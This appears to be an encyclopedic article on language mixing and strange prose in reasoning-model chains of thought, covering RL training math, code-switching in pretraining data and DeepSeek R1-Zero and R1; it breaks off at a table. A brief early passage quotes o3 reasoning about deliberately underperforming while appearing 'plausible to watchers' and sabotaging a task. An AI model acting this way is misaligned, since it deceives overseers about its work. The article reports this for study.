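# Language mixing and nonstandard prose in the chains of thought of reasoning models

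## How reasoning models learn to write a chain of thought

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known examples. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards them for correct answers. Most of a typical chain of thought reads like a person working through a problem on paper, but parts of it switch languages, use ordinary words in unusual senses, or stop reading as standard prose.

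*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange et al., 2025) gives an example of a model switching languages while working out how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model works out in English that the least common multiple is 60. Its next sentence begins 接下来,我需要找出 ("Next, I need to find"), and it checks the multiples of 60 in Chinese. It then returns to English and correctly answers that there is one.

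Odd vocabulary is harder to spot than a switch between languages. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a passage from o3's chain of thought about deliberately doing badly on a task: "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests." Every word is English, but "watchers" seems to mean whoever may be reading the model's reasoning.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates language mixing and nonstandard prose or brings out habits the model had already learned from multilingual and informal text. The answer depends largely on how each stage of training changes the model's wording.

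### Pressure on wording at each stage

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The result is called the base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). At this stage the model learns to match the corpus, which contains worked solutions among many other kinds of document. The base model therefore gives some probability to every style in which people write solutions, tidy or not.

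Many developers then add mid-training. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an intermediate stage that refines data quality, adapts the optimization schedule and extends the length of text a model can handle. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the data shift from general web text toward code, science and reasoning, while the learning rate falls almost to zero. This stage influences wording more specifically than pre-training does, because the data often include chains of thought that developers have chosen. For *EngGPT2* (2026), developers filtered the reasoning data for correct language labels and consistent structure. Mid-training also affects how well a model responds to later RL. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Llama models, which usually respond poorly to RL, came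 close to the stronger Qwen models after mid-training on structured reasoning data. If the mid-training data came from an earlier reasoning model, the new model may inherit that model's habits of phrasing before its own RL begins.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) influences wording most directly. The model learns to give a higher probability to each token of a complete example response to a prompt, including any chain of thought. To make such examples for R1, DeepSeek had annotators rewrite some chains of thought in a conversational style, then used the rewrites as patterns for more. SFT does not itself favour clear prose, so a model trained on cryptic examples will write cryptically.

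The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes responses, and each one is checked automatically, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running code against tests. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL directly from the base model, using one reward for accuracy and another for putting the reasoning between the right tags, neither of which depended on the words between the tags.

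Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, formalize this contrast between SFT and RLVR as a theorem. They define a model's language drift as the expected divergence between human language and the model's writing, given the same prompts. They prove that drift has a finite upper bound under SFT that keeps reducing its error on a fixed dataset. Drift has no upper bound under RLVR that never lowers the expected reward, because the chain of thought can change in any way as long as the answers stay right. The theorem shows that RLVR allows unlimited drift, but Sullivan and Koller note that RLVR "does not in itself cause language drift". Their formal model also leaves out the penalty that many real training runs include to keep a model near its starting point.

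### From one score to a change in wording

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind R1-Zero and many later models, first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model samples a group of *G* responses, and each response *i* receives a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*. Its advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

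Suppose that 4 of 16 responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

GRPO applies this number to every token of the response. In a correct response, the decisive algebraic step, a stray "hmm" and a sentence in Chinese all get +1.73. *SAEPO* (2026), which proposes a finer-grained method, says that this approach "does not distinguish the contributions of individual tokens". Training can therefore reinforce a phrase that did not help produce the correct answer.

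The failures in the group provide a partial correction. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, worked out the effect on any feature that a response either has or lacks. Let *n* be the number of correct responses, *k*⁺ the number of correct responses with the feature, and *k*⁻ the number of wrong responses with it. The net push on the feature is then proportional to

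$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

that is, to its share among the successes minus its share among the failures. If Chinese sentences occur in 2 of the 4 correct responses and 3 of the 12 wrong ones, the difference is 50% minus 25%, and training makes Chinese more likely. If they occur in 6 of the 12 wrong ones, the push is zero. So a habit that makes no difference to correctness should get no steady push over many groups, although chance imbalances can still move it in either direction.

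When every response in a group succeeds, or every response fails, all the advantages are zero and there are no differences to learn from. This matters for rare behavior. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on a puzzle game in which a usually reliable tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. They varied how often the training games showed the switch. When it was rare, a run of RL nearly always learned it for all nine test rules or for none. The best predictor was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. About 10 such groups gave a 10% chance of learning the switch, 35 gave 50% and 80 gave 90%. In runs with too few such groups, RL made the switch even rarer. Switching tools helps win this game, while changing language may not help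 a model succeed, but the result is a reason to expect that two runs from similar base models could end up with quite different habits.

Most descriptions of GRPO also include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before RL. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. GRPO estimates it for each token as

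$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> and π<sub>θ</sub> are the probabilities that the reference model and the model in training give to that token. The estimate is zero when the two agree and grows as they separate.

The penalty for diverging from the reference model is in principle the only part of the procedure that constrains the wording of the chain of thought, but it can be weak. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.04, and R1-Zero used 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, in a run of 10,400 steps, to give it room to explore without losing stability. With a moving reference, the penalty limits how fast the language can change but sets no fixed limit on how far. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues left the penalty out. Even a strong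 penalty would favour whatever the reference model tends to write, readable or not. If the reference model often switches to Chinese, the trained model incurs little penalty for doing the same.

### Four kinds of nonstandard text

Language mixing is the use of a language other than the prompt's, or of several languages together. Wang and colleagues measured it by using software to identify the language of each line of a chain of thought, then computing the entropy of the language proportions. The entropy is zero for a single language and rises as the mixture becomes more even. Sullivan and Koller doubt that mixing always counts as language drift, since bilingual people also switch languages in conversation.

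In semantic drift, existing words take on new meanings, which neither a language detector nor a spelling checker will catch. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) found that "watchers" and a few other terms increasingly referred to oversight from outside the task. Finding those terms took extensive reading by hand.

Compressed shorthand omits articles, connectives and explanations that a reader would need but the writer can do without. The o3 passage quoted by 1a3orn contains a mild example, "we can sabotage in more direct way", which omits "a" before "more". A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The unintelligibility is ours* compared o3's reasoning before safety training to illegible personal notes. Someone who knows the task can often fill in what is missing.

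Degenerate repetition is looping over the same words without visible progress, as in another o3 fragment from 1a3orn, "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", which is not an obvious shortening of a fuller sentence. The four can overlap in one passage, and all of them reduce legibility, which is how well a human or another model can follow the reasoning. But they may have different causes, so evidence about one is weak evidence about another.

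### Amplification and novelty

Amplification is the view that RL increases the frequency of a way of writing that the base model already produced, while novelty is the view that RL introduces one that the base model never or almost never produced. Both are claims about rates, so researchers can test them by sampling model outputs.

The terms come from a wider debate about ability. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarizes the best-known evidence for amplification, from Yue and colleagues (2025), who measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Models after RL did better when *k* was small, but their base models often caught up with enough attempts, which suggests that the base models could already produce the successful solutions. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a counterexample. Their base model, trained on chains of symbol rewriting, solved none of the problems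 in the two hardest groups even with 1,024 attempts at each, while the model after RL could solve such problems within 16. It did so with shortcuts that combined several familiar steps into one. However, these studies measure correct answers, and a model could write familiar or strange prose whether or not the problems it solves are new.

The direct way to test whether a wording was already present in the base model is to give that model the same prompts many times and count how often the wording appears. A claim that the base model never uses it needs to include the number of samples, because a form that the model produces once in 10,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,024 samples. R1-Zero's training run drew 512 responses at each of its 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in total, so the same form would have appeared more than 500 times even if its rate had never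 changed.

A stronger test is to change the starting rate deliberately. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) used SFT to make a chosen string more or less likely, then studied how RL behaved from each starting point. If RL amplifies language switching that is already present, the outcome should depend heavily on how often the model switched languages before RL.

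Most evidence about deployed models is less controlled than this. It falls into four grades:

| Grade | What researchers observe | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The form appears in samples from the base model | Amplification: RL had something to work with |
| 2 | A known form becomes much more frequent during RL | Either view, until someone measures the starting rate |
| 3 | A known word gains a new meaning | Novelty in how the model uses the word, though the word itself is old |
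| 4 | A string has no known antecedent in base-model samples or human text | Novelty, if the search was thorough |

Frequency is the easiest of these things to measure, but it is not enough to show whether training amplified an existing form or introduced a new one. A form that ends up in half of all responses may have started in one response out of twenty, which is plainly amplification, or in one out of ten million, which is novelty for most practical purposes. A graph of the later part of training could look the same in both cases. Comparison with ordinary human text does not reveal the starting rate either, because the base model's rate on the same prompts may be quite different.

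A style of writing can quickly become dominant during RL even if the model already knew it. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), a small model pretrained on math solutions in several formats switched within the first epoch of RL to writing mostly in one that had been less common at the start. *Select and Improve* (2026) offers the explanation that RL teaches the model to apply whichever known strategy works best on each problem, which makes the visible features of that strategy more common.

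Whether a form counts as new also depends on how narrowly one defines it. In one of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular rule during RL, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit from the other rules. Anyone who looked at that rule alone would have called the behavior new. Similarly, a base model might never switch to Chinese in the middle of a Ukrainian geometry problem but still switch languages often enough elsewhere for RL to spread the habit.

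## Mixed-language and informal text in pretraining data and base models

According to *Multilingual Large Language Models Are Not (Yet) Code-Switchers* (2023), code-switching, or mixing languages, is common in multilingual communities, but researchers have trouble collecting good examples because it is mostly colloquial. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, summarize why people do it. Speakers switch to quote something in its original language, to repeat a phrase for emphasis or clarity, or to express an ethnic or linguistic identity. They also switch to a stronger language when they are less proficient in the one they are using.

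Lin and Jurgens examined about 7,000 chains of thought from 15 models prompted in 18 languages. Like people, the models often quoted material in its original language or switched to a language they handled better. They were less like people in which languages they chose. Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts often led to reasoning mainly in Chinese, which has an unrelated script, whereas Lin and Jurgens had expected mixing between related or neighboring languages. Because the study covered finished models, researchers need to look at the training data and at models before RLVR to find out where the mixing began.

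### Mixed-language text in pretraining corpora

Even corpora described as English contain other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran fastText, a language identification program, on the lines of six well-known corpora. It classified 0.78% of the training data for RoBERTa, a widely used English model of the time, as non-English. For T5, another model, the figure was 0.22%, even though its corpus had already been filtered for English. In the larger corpora, such percentages amount to hundreds of millions of tokens.

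Blevins and Zettlemoyer also read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. Most were entirely in another language. In T5's corpus, 22 of the 200 mixed English with another language. Some flagged lines were actually English, including 55 of the 200 from a collection of stories. One misclassified line, from a corpus of books, was "Dere's buzzards circlin ova dem trees." Software that misclassifies dialect as a foreign language may also overcount language mixing in a terse or sloppy chain of thought.

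Line-by-line counts don't show how languages combine within a document. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) measured this in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* for the training data of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. They split the data into documents or fragments of up to 2,048 tokens and labeled the language of every token. They counted a fragment as bilingual if it contained a sustained run of English and a sustained run of one of 44 other languages. About 1.4% of fragments were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence and its translation.

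They then read 100 of the English–French fragments. Forty contained translations or closely related content in both languages, 24 had unrelated texts on the same page, and 21 cited names or publications in the original language. Only 10 were code-switching in the ordinary sense, mostly in social media conversations, and the other five were detection errors. If the other language pairs resemble English–French, code-switching made up about 0.14% of PaLM's training fragments.

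A later study of web data found a similar amount of bilingual text but far more code-switching. For *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) sampled 60 billion tokens each of English, German, Spanish and French. They kept the 5% of documents whose sentences showed a noticeable mixture of languages, then had a Llama model check and classify them. About 2% of all documents were truly bilingual, and 72% of those were code-switching, so code-switching documents made up about 1.4% of the corpus, ten times the rough figure for PaLM.

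Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of code-switching. Shao and colleagues counted an article with a foreign quotation or technical term as code-switching, while Briakou and colleagues put names and citations in a separate category. Even so, much of the newer material is informal. The largest sources of English–French code-switching included Pinterest (roughly 25%), forums (10%) and Amazon (8%), which has mixed-language reviews.

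The most relevant language pair for DeepSeek's models is English and Chinese, and switching is far more common in Chinese documents than in English ones. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found switches into Chinese in 0.4% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus of educational web pages. In a similar Chinese corpus, about half the documents switched into English. Most of those switches were single terms such as "Microsoft" or "CAR-T", and about 3% were whole sentences.

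Switching from English to Chinese for several sentences, as some reasoning models do, is rarer, but it also occurs in pretraining data. One page in FineWeb-Edu asks in English whether the reader can name some traditional Chinese festivals, explains in Chinese what the exam question requires of candidates, and returns to English for a sample answer. The chain of thought about multiples of 60 follows much the same pattern. Even if documents of this kind supplied just 0.1% of DeepSeek-V3-Base's 14.8 trillion training tokens, that would be about 15 billion tokens.

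Experiments that remove mixed-language text show that it can affect what a model learns. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 times as much English as Chinese. When they replaced every code-switched document with a single-language one, the model's perplexity on Chinese text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) was 66.0, compared with 40.5 in a control run that replaced the same number of other documents. Shao and colleagues, who used equal amounts of each language, saw a narrower effect. Removing all bilingual documents cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8, but scores on understanding and reasoning tests changed by at most 4%. Restoring only the code-switched documents raised the translation score to just 12.4, while restoring only the documents containing translations raised it to 20.2. Code-switched text may matter more when one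 of the languages is scarce.

In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert switches between languages into a small corpus of English, Dutch and Chinese. Models trained on this mixed text represented equivalent sentences in different languages more similarly, and still did so after further training on single-language documents.

These figures don't measure how often a model will switch languages. A language model learns which text follows which context, so training on a French phrase from a Pinterest page mainly makes French more likely on similar pages. It may have little effect on whether the model uses French when solving a geometry problem in English.

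### Forum threads, chat and damaged pages

Pretraining data also contain a lot of informal writing in a single language. Half of PaLM's training data was social media conversations, compared with 13% for books and 4% for Wikipedia. People sometimes think aloud, interrupt themselves and correct themselves in such conversations, though Briakou and colleagues did not count how often.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, for text that resembles a chain of thought. The search looked for passages similar to phrases that GPT-4o had generated as typical of a model suddenly reconsidering its approach. Many matches came from discussion forums, where several people proposed approaches, backtracked and fixed errors. A model trained to predict a whole thread learns to continue one person's attempt with another person's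 objection. The paper raises the possibility that long chains of thought originate in human dialogue. It also notes that forums are a common source in OpenWebMath, so a search there would tend to find them anyway.

These passages seem to be numerous but thinly spread. Finished solutions usually leave out false starts, and *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) found that backtracking and verification were infrequent in the 200,000 documents it analyzed from OpenWebMath and FineMath, another mathematical collection.

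Web pages also contain text that nobody wrote as continuous prose. In one example from Shao and colleagues, an English passage about letting forest fires burn is followed directly by a French notice about installing Flash Player. Blevins and Zettlemoyer found lines with no natural language, including 22 of the 200 they read from the story collection. Training on such pages exposes a base model to some abrupt changes of subject and strings that are hard to interpret.

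There is much less evidence about compressed shorthand, such as lecture notes or a mathematician's private jottings. Language-identification software has no label for English without articles and connectives, so the corpus counts above provide no baseline for it.

### Language confusion before reasoning training

Models already wrote in the wrong language before developers trained them to reason. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, named this error "language confusion" and built a benchmark for it in 15 languages. In the simpler of its two settings, a user writes in one language and expects a reply in the same language. FastText checks the language of each line, and a reply fails if any line is in the wrong language. The table gives the average percentage of replies that passed in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and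 Chinese.

| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7 | 12.1 |
| Command R | 85.9 | 99.6 |
| Command R+ | 78.4 | 99.2 |

Between 1.5% and about 22% of the base models' replies contained a line in the wrong language, although replies were at most 100 tokens long. That is a substantial rate for RL to start from. But the test checks only the language, so a base model can pass by continuing a Hindi prompt in Hindi without answering it.

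Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, sharply raised the pass rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Marchisio and colleagues attributed the sharp drop in Llama's pass rate to fine-tuning data that were mostly English, and tested this on Command R's base model. Across all the benchmark's languages, SFT on English examples alone lowered the model's pass rate from 86% to 78%, while SFT on a mixture with 10% multilingual data raised it to 98%. The choice of fine-tuning examples can therefore cause a large increase in switching without any RLVR.

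Marchisio and colleagues also examined 1,500 tokens of Command R's output and found nine points where it slipped from Chinese into English. The average entropy of the model's next-token predictions was 1.23 at those points and 0.36 elsewhere, so several continuations were plausible where the language switched. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, made stray English words more common. Among otherwise correct replies, the share without one fell from 97.2% at temperature 0 to 86.5% at temperature 1. This matters for RL because developers sample GRPO's groups of responses with some randomness.

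Randomness explains only part of the switching. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen3-8B at points where a token from the wrong language was among the candidates. The wrong-language token was the most likely one 57% of the time, and in those cases always choosing the most likely token would not have prevented the switch. However, a token in the right language was nearly always among the top three.

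Part of the cause lies in how a model scores its candidates. The score, or logit, for token *i* is the product of the model's internal state *h* and a stored vector *e<sub>i</sub>* for that token:

$$\mathrm{logit}_i = h \cdot e_i = \lVert h\rVert\,\lVert e_i\rVert\cos(h,e_i)$$

When a token fits the context, a longer vector gives it a higher score. In Qwen3-8B, about 11% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of tokens from languages with little training data. This helps explain why Chinese characters appear in Hebrew sentences, but not why models switch between English and Chinese, since both languages have many long vectors.

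Unintended language switches had become uncommon in leading models by 2025. On a translation test, Zhang and colleagues found stray Chinese or Japanese characters in 2.27% of Qwen3-235B-Instruct's responses, 0.67% of DeepSeek-V3.1's, 0.57% of GPT-5-Chat's and none of Claude Sonnet 4's. These models had all been through extensive further training, so the rates are weak evidence about their base models. Zhang and colleagues also point out that many switches are legitimate, such as a Chinese comment in English-based code or the word "Python" in a Thai sentence.

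The closest baseline for reasoning problems comes from Wang and colleagues' study of language mixing. They gave logic puzzles in six languages to three models and to the smaller reasoners that DeepSeek made from them by SFT on R1's output. Average language entropy rose from 0.17 in Qwen2.5-32B to 0.26 in its R1-trained version, and from 0.07 to 0.23 for Llama 3.3 70B. On Chinese prompts, however, the 32B model's entropy fell from 0.26 to 0.09. SFT usually increased the mixing already present in these models.

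### Self-correcting phrases before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek reported that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during R1-Zero's training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such language in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for that run. They gave it 500 competition math questions in R1-Zero's prompt format, and its responses included "Aha! I can use this" and "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking." The stage direction in asterisks looks more like online chat than a textbook.

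Liu and colleagues counted self-correction by combining a keyword search with classification by GPT-4o-mini, because each method made mistakes. The keyword search flagged "check again" in a solution that was only describing a loop, and GPT-4o-mini misclassified routine testing of successive multiples as self-correction. With the combined method, they found self-correction in DeepSeek-V3-Base and nearly all the other base models, though R1-Zero did it more often. Common phrases differed by model family. Llama models often wrote "think again", while "re-evaluate" appeared in Qwen2.5 responses but never in responses from DeepSeek's models.

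This is good evidence that R1-Zero's training amplified an existing behavior, but it does not give a starting rate for every word, since Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their keyword list because it produced too many false matches. Their prompt also said that the assistant first thinks through the problem "in the mind", which may have encouraged the model to write like someone thinking aloud.

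In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. On math problems, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote the word 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, which included chains of thought. The first figure may be unreliable because the pretrained checkpoint solved only 0.1% of the problems and may have written few real solutions. But the word was common before RL began, and its rate rose further, from 4.9 to 12.4, during OLMo-3's own RL run from the base model.

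Kou and colleagues examined 18 RL runs that started from Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral base models, all of which hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. Other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not take its place. In contrast, 13 of 14 models that began without the word started using it when fine-tuned on chains of thought.

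The exception among the RL runs shows how hard it can be to rule out a latent habit in a base model. A Qwen3 base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After RL, it wrote the word 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, more than 100 times as often. A smaller sample could easily have missed that one occurrence and made the word look new after RL. Kou and colleagues suspect that the model had already picked up the word during Qwen3's pretraining, which included extra reasoning and synthetic data.

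RL does not necessarily amplify a word that is already frequent. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model on 512 solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", which brought the word's rate to 7.5 per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of RL, the word did not appear in three million tokens. Many of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and earned no reward, but the word also nearly disappeared when the researchers raised the limit. When they ran their own version of GRPO, without a KL penalty, from the OLMo-3 base model, the rate of "Wait" fell slightly. Their RL evidence is limited to English math problems and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

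Few developers release enough of their models and data for others to repeat this analysis on the best-known reasoning models. DeepSeek published the weights of V3-Base but not its training data, so researchers can sample the model but can't trace a phrase to its source. Neither the base models nor the training data for o3 and the Claude models are public. Newer base models are also a less reliable guide to what a model learns from human writing, because their pretraining data may include text written by other models. For that reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) used OpenAI's older davinci-002 as its main base model.

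## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1: language mixing and the reward against it

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1-Zero and R1 in January 2025. It trained R1-Zero to test whether RL alone could teach a base model to reason, and R1 to produce reasoning that people would want to read. R1-Zero's chains of thought mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. The company has described both models in unusual detail, and R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to add information about its training data and describe the model in less human terms.

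### The R1-Zero run

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, directly to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning first. It used a short template to instruct the model to reason before answering and to enclose each part in tags. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company explains that it limited its instructions to this format to see how the model would develop without being told to reflect or to use a particular strategy.

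The training problems covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, all in Chinese or English. A correct mathematical answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, programs had to pass tests, and the science questions were multiple choice. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge responses because a model in large-scale training can learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes, so no judge assessed how readable the chain of thought was.

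At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Over the run's 10,400 steps, the KL penalty used 26 reference models in turn, and only the first was the base model. If a habit had spread by step 4,000, the penalty would have helped preserve it from then on.

According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the run took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 processors, which would cost about $202,000 to rent for that time. DeepSeek reported only one run from this base model, so it is hard to know whether a second run would have mixed languages as much.

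R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high school students, started at 15.6%. DeepSeek first reported a final score of 71.0% and later reported 77.9%. Human competitors averaged 37.8%. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, another set of competition problems, the model's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The responses were also hard to read. Some of them mixed languages, and DeepSeek warns that without some control this can happen whatever language the question is in. The company did not report how often it happened, and the rate may depend on the task. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual pattern puzzles, found little or no sign of these problems when it tested R1-Zero, although other people had reported them online.

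V3-Base was trained mostly on Chinese and English data, and DeepSeek suggests in the supplement that this "might be the cause" of the mixing when no reward discourages it. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* gives the same explanation without the "might".

Bilingual training data would explain why the two languages were English and Chinese, but not why mixing became a problem in R1-Zero, since V3-Base was trained on the same data. To find out how much RL increased the mixing, researchers would need to count the language switches in V3-Base's responses to R1-Zero's training prompts.

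DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero's reasoning ability is close to the amplification view. V3-Base's pretraining data came only from web pages and e-books, and DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic text. However, some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the data included a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek concludes that the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and RL could identify the good ones and make them more likely. V3-Base's training data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released the first version of o1, so the model probably did not learn its habits from o1's output.

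### How a correct answer can reinforce a switch

Suppose that R1-Zero writes 16 responses to a geometry question in English. Six are correct, and two of those six switch to Chinese for a few sentences. All 16 use the right tags, so they all earn the same format reward, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. For accuracy, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each correct response has an advantage of

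$$A = \frac{1 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx 1.29$$

Each wrong response has an advantage of about −0.77. Every token in the six correct responses gets an advantage of 1.29, including the tokens in the Chinese sentences. The update makes those sentences more likely in that context, even if the same steps in English would have led to the same answer.

The ten wrong responses also affect whether switching becomes more common overall. If three of them switch too, the increase almost disappears. Over thousands of groups, training consistently favors switching only if it is correlated with success, but that doesn't have to mean switching helps. For example, a model might switch more often in its longer responses, which might be correct more often because they include more checking.

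### "Wait" and nine other words

DeepSeek measured how R1-Zero's use of self-correcting words grew during training, but not how its language mixing changed. Three people each listed words that suggest reflection, then merged their lists into one of ten words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". DeepSeek reported that the combined count of all ten rose five- to sevenfold.

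"Wait" followed a more uneven path than the total. It was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. A well-known example in *DeepSeek-R1* comes from an intermediate version of the model, which was trying to solve the equation

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$$

The model squares both sides twice and reaches a fourth-degree equation. Later it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the original equation.

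The increase in the combined count may partly reflect longer responses. The axis of DeepSeek's chart runs to 14,000, so the chart appears to show totals, not a rate per thousand tokens. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands over the same run, and longer responses would contain more of these words even if the model used each word at a constant rate. This is especially true of "but" and "however", which appear in almost any long explanation.

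Length is a weaker explanation for the rise in "wait", because the word was almost absent at first. But the spikes came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, at step 8,200. Responses became longer, and the model had more room to go back over its work.

DeepSeek interprets the pattern as the model learning different forms of reflection at different stages. The growth of "wait" is good evidence that RL can make a model use a word it already knows much more often, but not that RL introduced the word, since Liu and colleagues found it in V3-Base's responses.

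### How DeepSeek made R1 more readable

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages, beginning with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand cold-start examples. To make them, it sampled several R1-Zero responses to each of thousands of prompts and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. It used automatic filters to check for repetition and language mixing. It then prompted DeepSeek-V3, its general chat model, to polish the reasoning and translate it into the language of the question, and people checked the results.

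The translation step suggests that much of what R1-Zero wrote in two languages could also be written in one. But DeepSeek did not publish a comparison of training on the translated reasoning and on the originals, so it is unclear whether translation removed anything useful.

The rewriting also made the model say "I" more often, whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek chose this style because it thought users would find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. It cautions that R1's vivid way of reasoning mainly reflects the company's design and does not show that the model has human-like intelligence. R1's conversational style is therefore poor evidence of what RL alone does to prose.

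In the second stage, DeepSeek applied RL to the fine-tuned model, and language mixing often appeared again, particularly when the training prompts involved several languages. V3-Base had learned from trillions of tokens of Chinese and English, so a few thousand clean cold-start examples may only have made switching rarer, leaving a tendency that RL could amplify. DeepSeek responded to the mixing by adding the language-consistency reward.

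For the third stage, the company sampled new responses from the resulting model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It threw out chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the output was still "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". It then added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. It fine-tuned V3-Base again on the whole set, so the final R1 was trained on the first RL model's output but does not build on its weights.

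The last stage was a second round of RL on a wider range of prompts. Reward models now scored some of the responses. The helpfulness score was based only on the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but the harmlessness score was based on the whole response, including the chain of thought. R1's reasoning was therefore under some pressure from a reward model, unlike R1-Zero's.

DeepSeek used translation, filtering and a reward to reduce language mixing in R1, so comparing R1 with R1-Zero doesn't isolate the reward's effect. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 may still reason and answer in English when the question is in a language other than Chinese or English. Developers working in other languages have since tried their own rewards.

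### The language-consistency reward

The reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\mathrm{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

DeepSeek added this to the accuracy reward with equal weight. For a question in English, the totals, excluding any format reward, are as follows.

| Chain of thought | Accuracy | Language | Total |
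|---|---:|---:|---:|
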